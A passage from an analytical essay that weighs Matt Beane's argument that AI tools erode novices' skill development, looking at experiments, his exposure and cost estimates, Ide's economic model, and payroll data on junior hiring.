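Beane and Beck disagree less than they seem to. On How to Be Awesome at Your Job, Beane said that some people who use the technology to the full build "ridiculously more skill" than they otherwise would, because they skip repetitive work and spend their time on the hard parts. He thinks such people are few. Yao describes an experiment by Autor and colleagues with practicing patent lawyers, which suggests that both men may be right about some juniors. The lawyers drafted better during three months of access to AI. On a later task without it, the junior lawyers did no better on average than a control group, but more of them did either well or badly.

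### Does "default use" explain the difference?

Beane's claim explains the Turkish results well, but not the customer service results, because those agents also used their tool as it came, with no setup to make them practice. Beane could answer that a system that makes suggestions during a live conversation is different from a chatbot that finishes the job. That is reasonable, but it changes his claim. The danger would then lie in tools that complete the task for the learner, whatever their settings, and this version fits the evidence better than his original.

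Shen and Tamkin's experiment also counts against a strict reading of the claim. The programmers who had AI all used the same assistant, which had no special instructions to teach them. The researchers sorted 24 of them by how they used it, and half fell into groups that learned fairly well. Four people who had the assistant write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to check or fix their code averaged 24%. But seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the programmers without AI. Two who got the code first and then questioned the assistant about it averaged 86%.

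These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. In the recordings, some participants copied the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. This took longer, but their quiz scores were not notably better, which suggests that a remedy must do more than make the work tedious.

So leaving the settings alone does not stop everyone from learning well, and Beane's word "likely" is about as strong as the evidence allows. His claim would be impossible to refute if he or a defender decided afterward that anyone who learned well had not really been using the chatbot by default. Researchers can avoid this by defining default use in terms of the software's settings before they see the results. They can then give some learners the plain version and others a modified one, and test everyone later without either. Bastani and colleagues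 did essentially that, and their experiment could have found that learners did better with the plain version.

### Custom instructions and learning modes

Beane's own remedy is to change ChatGPT's settings, which let a user write standing instructions for every conversation. He condensed his book into two short paragraphs of instructions and published them at the end of the essay. In them, he asks the chatbot to annoy him enough that he does some things himself, to point out other matters connected to the work, and to push him toward other people. With instructions like these, the analyst's chatbot might suggest that she try combining the tables first, ask her how the warehouse records an order, and ask who at the company would know.

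Beane describes one success with the instructions he wrote for ChatGPT. When he requested code to predict when rocket boosters would land near Santa Barbara, the reply included a question about whether he could connect with anyone local, and he is now in touch with a club of rocket enthusiasts. But he admits that he dismisses at least 90% of the suggestions, and he calls his method "ham-fisted". A junior with a deadline, who didn't write the instructions, will probably ignore even more.

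The Turkish experiment gives another reason for doubt. PsyPost notes that even GPT Base was instructed to act as a math tutor. Students still used it as a crutch, presumably because it gave them the answer when they asked. GPT Tutor withheld the answer. Beane's instructions mostly produce offers that the user can decline, so they may be closer to GPT Base.

Some juniors set themselves stricter rules. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who mostly decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. One said she used it only for things she already knew how to do. This is sensible, but it depends on her having learned those things first, and Bastos and Ribeiro worry that shallow learning with AI makes it harder to acquire the judgment that checking requires.

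Software can also require learners to make the effort. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a tool that made novice programmers explain the AI's code before they could continue. This took them about 14 minutes, but the AI made up for much of that time by writing the code quickly.

In the podcast interview, Beane compares expecting users to protect themselves to "asking cigarette smokers to install their own filters". He wants OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to switch the nudges on for everyone and let people turn them down, because he expects that some would but millions wouldn't bother. He also advises companies that buy AI systems to give each vendor two extra weeks to show that employees will build more skill with its product than with a competitor's. In July 2025 he said that no AI company had made skill-building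 the default.

Companies now offer some features in this direction. Shen and Tamkin mention ChatGPT's Study Mode and the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These could help someone who has already decided to learn. But they don't meet Beane's demand, because they are separate modes that leave the ordinary product unchanged, and the analyst who wants her chart in ten minutes has no reason to choose one. Beane also wants the chatbot to send people to each other, so a mode that only explains things better wouldn't be enough.

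Microsoft sells these tools, yet its 2025 research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, warns that general-purpose chatbots without guardrails can damage critical thinking. The industry can hardly be unaware of the risk, and a more likely obstacle to adding guardrails is that customers want the answer. Beane acknowledges this on the podcast How to Be Awesome at Your Job, where he imagines a chatbot telling a user that it is too early to look at the manual and the user replying "go to hell, give me the PDF". The user may also be right, since a senior analyst who has combined those tables a hundred times would learn nothing from doing it again, and a default setting has to serve both her and the junior.

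Yao also favors AI that gives hints and leaves the solving to the learner, but proposes testing people without AI as well. Learners who know they will have to perform without AI, in an exam or a job interview, have a reason to practice properly however their chatbot is set up. A committee at MIT has similarly proposed that courses allow unrestricted AI on assignments but prohibit it in the main assessment. Yao cautions that the contest data can't show whether such a test makes people practice or only picks out those who already do.

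## Whether the loss of expertise is large and corrects itself

Beane thinks the loss of expertise is enormous and that the economy will not repair it without help. Even if AI keeps some novices from learning, the loss might instead be small, or employers might notice and repair it. His figures for the size of the loss are among the weakest parts of his case.

### The 2.7 billion workers and the trillion dollars

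In the October 2024 talk that IT Revolution summarizes, Beane said research by colleagues at OpenAI and the Wharton School showed that about 80% of working adults were at least 15% exposed to language models. He inferred that 2.7 billion adults may be losing their main path from novice to expert. The summary doesn't show the calculation, but 2.7 billion is 80% of about 3.4 billion, roughly the world's workforce.

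The estimate comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which covers only the United States. They found that around 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, and that a language model could make about 15% of all American work tasks significantly faster without lowering quality. Beane seems to have merged the two results. The American percentage also probably overstates global exposure, because farming and street trading employ a much larger share of people worldwide than in the United States.

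The threshold of 10% of tasks is also low, amounting to four hours of a forty-hour week if tasks take equal time. About 19% of American workers could see at least half of their tasks affected, and using 19% in the same multiplication gives roughly 640 million people.

Neither total measures lost learning. An exposed worker may already be an expert, may never use AI, or may use it only for tasks she would learn nothing from. She may also learn from it, as the customer service agents apparently did. A measure of exposure to language models would also miss cases like that of Kristen, who lost chances to practice because of a surgical robot. To estimate lost expertise from exposure, a researcher would need to know how many people in each occupation are still learning, how much practice they lose, and what they later cannot do. Nobody has this information for more than a few occupations.

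Beane gives even less evidence for the money figure. In the June 2024 adaptation of his book, he calls the loss a "multitrillion-dollar problem". He starts from estimates that the skills gap, the skills an industry needs but cannot find, costs global manufacturing a trillion dollars. He then tells readers to multiply that by every industry, and cites surveys in which chief executives worry about talent. On the podcast *How to Be Awesome at Your Job*, he said a trillion dollars came from the best analysis he had been able to do, but he did not describe the analysis. No fuller calculation seems to be public.

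A skills gap can come from retirements, low pay, poor schools or factories in places where few people want to live, and manufacturers complained of one long before ChatGPT. Beane's trillion-dollar figure doesn't separate the cost of novices losing their place in the work from the cost of the gap that would exist anyway. The cost of novices losing their place could still be very large.

### Why the bill arrives late and goes to someone else

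Beane has a much better argument for why the problem might persist. In the 2024 talk he compared developing a novice to a capital investment, in which a company spends money now on a capability that pays off later. A company that stops investing looks more profitable for a while.

Beane says surgery has already been through this. Newly qualified surgeons were legally allowed to use the robot, and the hospitals they joined had bought one and needed to earn back the cost. But many of these surgeons were neither competent nor confident. In the book adaptation, Kristen's first independent robotic operation takes seven hours instead of three, and her patient loses about ten times as much blood as her mentor's would have. Hospitals responded with remedial training, which they called "proctoring" or "sabbaticals". According to Beane, this took senior people out of service for six to nine months,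 and the hospital lost revenue and treated fewer patients during that time.

The hospital that trained Kristen got faster operations, and the one that hired her paid for the retraining. Beane told Korte in July 2026 that surgeons and the public were paying as well. He compares the problem to pollution for this reason, and he sees a role for government. The surgical case shows how the cost can move from one employer to another, but Beane has not published figures for how many hospitals retrained surgeons or what it cost them.

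*The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that governments should identify the market failure that needs fixing before they steer AI. That is a good test for Beane's argument, because his comparison with pollution is only partly right. Unlike people who live downwind of a factory and have no contract with it, a novice chooses her employer and can ask what she will learn there. An employer that keeps its staff for twenty years will also suffer if it neglects their training. The comparison fits best where people train in one place and work in another, as surgeons usually do.

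*The AI Skill Trap* argues that the loss of expertise harms others, much as pollution does, because people who lose expertise produce worse data for training later AI systems. The paper argues that individual workers have no reason to consider this when they decide how much to use AI, so they use it more than would be best for society.

### A 1.4-fold gain against a fixed ceiling

Beane told Korte that he used to treat skill development as separate from productivity, or complementary to it. He now says that it is "the change in your productivity over time". He thinks many companies are unknowingly making a bet in which their productivity rises at once to 1.4 times its old level, but then stays fixed or slowly declines.

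As a made-up example, suppose one firm takes the deal and produces 140 units every year. Another keeps its novices in the work, produces 100 units in the first year, and grows by 5% a year as they learn. After seven years of growth, the second firm produces about 141 units a year, slightly more than the first. But its total output doesn't catch up until the end of the fourteenth year, when each firm has produced about 1,960 units. After that, the second firm is ahead overall.

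A firm also has to decide how much it values output that far in the future. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, so that $110 next year is worth $100 today, the learning firm's total output takes about nineteen years to catch up. At any discount rate above 17.5%, it never catches up, even if its 5% growth continues forever. An executive who expects to leave in five years has little reason to wait for either date.

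Staff turnover makes the deal even more tempting. On the same numbers, a junior who leaves after four years produces 431 units for the firm if she spends those years learning, and 560 if she uses the tool and learns nothing. If she has learned, her next employer gets someone who can produce about 122 units a year, without having paid for her training. A rational firm can therefore take a deal that leaves the industry worse off, which is Beane's point about costs that fall on others.

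All of this assumes that the ceiling is fixed. If better tools raise the first firm's output by 2% a year, the second firm needs almost twelve years to reach the same annual output, and at 5% a year it never does. AI tools have been improving quickly, so Beane needs to explain why a firm that relies on them would stop improving. He concedes that the recent layoffs might raise long-term productivity, and says there is not nearly enough research.

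His new definition of skill development adds to the difficulty. If a firm's tools improve and its productivity rises while its people learn nothing, the firm has developed skill under the new definition, but not under his older idea of skill as reliable results under pressure. Anyone using the new definition has to hold the tool constant, or take it away, before attributing a rise in productivity to people.

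### Ide's model of passing on knowledge

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, makes a more careful version of the long-run argument in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). He cites Beane's work and thanks him for comments, so his model is best read as a development of Beane's idea rather than as independent support for it.

In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully write it down. Each expert oversees a fixed number of routine tasks. Machines do some of them, and novices do the rest. A novice who works for an expert ends up with the same skill as that expert.

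Each active expert employs more than one novice, so the best experts' skills spread to more people in each generation. The least skilled experts attract no novices, so their methods disappear. If each expert employs *n* novices, output grows by a factor of *n* to the power θ per period, where θ describes how many exceptionally skilled experts there are. The economy therefore grows faster when the best experts take on more novices.

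Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings. They can't borrow either, since no lender can seize tacit knowledge if they fail to repay. They can at most work for nothing, so a top expert never collects the full value of what her novices will later earn and pass on. When a machine can do a novice's tasks, the expert counts the extra output but ignores part of the future loss of expertise. This may answer AEI's question about the market failure.

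If machines become able to do more of the routine tasks, output rises at once, partly because machines do those tasks better and partly because the novices they displace go to work with less skilled experts, who can then start producing. But those novices now learn from worse mentors and later become worse mentors themselves. In Ide's illustration, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Output jumps by about 68%, but growth per period drops from 30% to 10%. By the third period after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines. His discount factor implies periods of about ten years, so the reversal takes around thirty years.

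Whether automation leaves people worse off overall depends on how much weight one gives the future. With Ide's illustrative values, including a discount rate of about 4% a year, automation lowers total discounted income by roughly 17%, excluding the cost of the machines. At 5% a year, it raises that income slightly. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that a person could accept every step of the model and still reasonably favor the automation.

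The harm in this scenario comes entirely from who works with whom, since nobody loses a job and every novice still gets practice. Ide's model assumes that novices always learn everything their mentor knows, so it poorly describes Kristen, who had an excellent surgeon a few feet away and learned very little from him. Ide has therefore found an additional way for automation to damage expertise, but his model leaves out the one Beane observed.

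Ide cites some evidence that early placement matters. In a study by Emanuel and colleagues, younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Oyer found that economists who graduated into a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterward. For AI itself, Ide has only anecdotal reports that graduates are moving to smaller, less prestigious firms.

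Automation can also speed up growth, if it saves experts enough supervision time that they run more projects and take on more novices in total. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing does no harm. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement than expansion. He suggests that where a tool weakens learning, governments could tax or limit it, subsidize junior jobs that come with good mentors, or support apprenticeships. His model would make a general tax on AI hard to justify, because it would also tax the tools that help experts take on more novices.

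### What has happened to junior jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the best recent data on young workers, taken from the records of the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms, and the August 2026 version runs through June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

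By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the paper emphasized estimates of 13% and 16%, but those came from a different method and aren't directly comparable.) Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more go. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly helped people do the tasks themselves. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

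Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they used résumés and job postings from American companies between 2015 and 2025, and found that companies that adopted generative AI hired fewer juniors after 2023. Ide reports the effect as a 9% fall in junior employment relative to companies that had not adopted it, with no fall for seniors. Here too, the main cause was slower hiring. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and the adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

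*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a rival explanation. It reports Iscenko and Millet's finding that in highly exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior jobs had fallen roughly in parallel since the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. When a firm stops hiring at every level, its employees age and nobody replaces the youngest, so the number of workers in their early twenties shrinks even if the firm isn't avoiding juniors in particular. This could produce much of the pattern in the payroll data without AI.

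Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. They don't claim that AI caused it. AI has probably contributed, since the declines are concentrated where people use it to automate tasks, but nobody has established how much.

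Both studies count jobs, but Beane's argument is about learning. If a company doubled its junior hiring but gave the new employees work that taught them nothing useful, these data would still show an improvement. A graduate who doesn't get a job at a bank may learn just as much elsewhere, and neither study measures what she can do five years later. Fewer junior jobs make it harder for a profession to produce experts, but the studies cannot show how large the shortage will be.

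There are some signs that the loss is correcting itself. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Salesforce was hiring 1,000 graduates and interns to help build its AI systems, and that Amazon planned to take 11,000 software engineering interns, about as many as before. But these are two companies with a commercial interest in optimism about AI, and the number of interns is weak evidence of how much they learn.

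Young people can also adjust to automation by choosing different first jobs. In *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, Gaur (2026) built a labor market model from résumé data in which these choices soften automation's effect on relative wages over the longer run. If experts become scarce, their pay should also rise, giving novices more reason to seek training and employers more reason to provide it.

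Beane replies that the adjustment will be too slow. In the 2024 talk he described ancient potters who worried about what would happen to apprentices once masters had the wheel. Those crafts had about five generations to adapt as the wheel spread, he said, and AI is spreading far faster. He is probably right that a shortage of experts takes years to fix, because a hospital short of robotic surgeons can't train them in a few months. That is a reason to expect a painful delay, but it doesn't show that the market would never respond.

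### Whether human experts will still be needed

A shortage of experts matters much less if AI can do their work. Beane told Korte that good software engineers were worried about staying better at taste, discretion, problem selection and architecture. He described these as capabilities that AI can "execute against but not originate". If he is right, a company that stops producing experts will eventually run out of people who can tell its AI what is worth doing.

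AI can already do a good deal of expert work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which AI systems matched or outperformed professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks. But the researchers had defined those tasks in advance, so the research doesn't test Beane's claim about choosing problems.

Ide raises the possibility that AI will come to encode tacit knowledge and apply it at scale, which would be more awkward for Beane. Novices might then learn some of it from a machine, and some of what today's experts know might become obsolete. Ide still expects much of the experts' knowledge to remain valuable, because people will have to judge when AI's output is reliable, but he does not derive this from the model.

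The payroll data support Beane a little. Among experienced workers, employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, so employers still seem willing to pay for it. But the data end in June 2026, and his argument is about experts employers will need years from now.

Some writers expect better AI to increase the need for experts. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that as answers become easy to get, people's work shifts toward framing problems and checking what AI produces, and that beginners who lean on AI may be the least prepared for this. This is a reasonable account of the present, but AI may also learn to do the checking. Rousse and Scapini's reason depends less on what AI can do. They argue that people should not hand answerability over to machines, so someone has to be able to answer for a decision. A hospital could hardly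 give that role to a surgeon who had only watched operations.

A resident who begins training now will not operate independently until the early 2030s. If AI keeps improving quickly, some of what she learns may be obsolete by then. But if a hospital stopped training surgeons on that assumption and was wrong, it would have to wait just as long for replacements, and it would need experienced surgeons to teach them.
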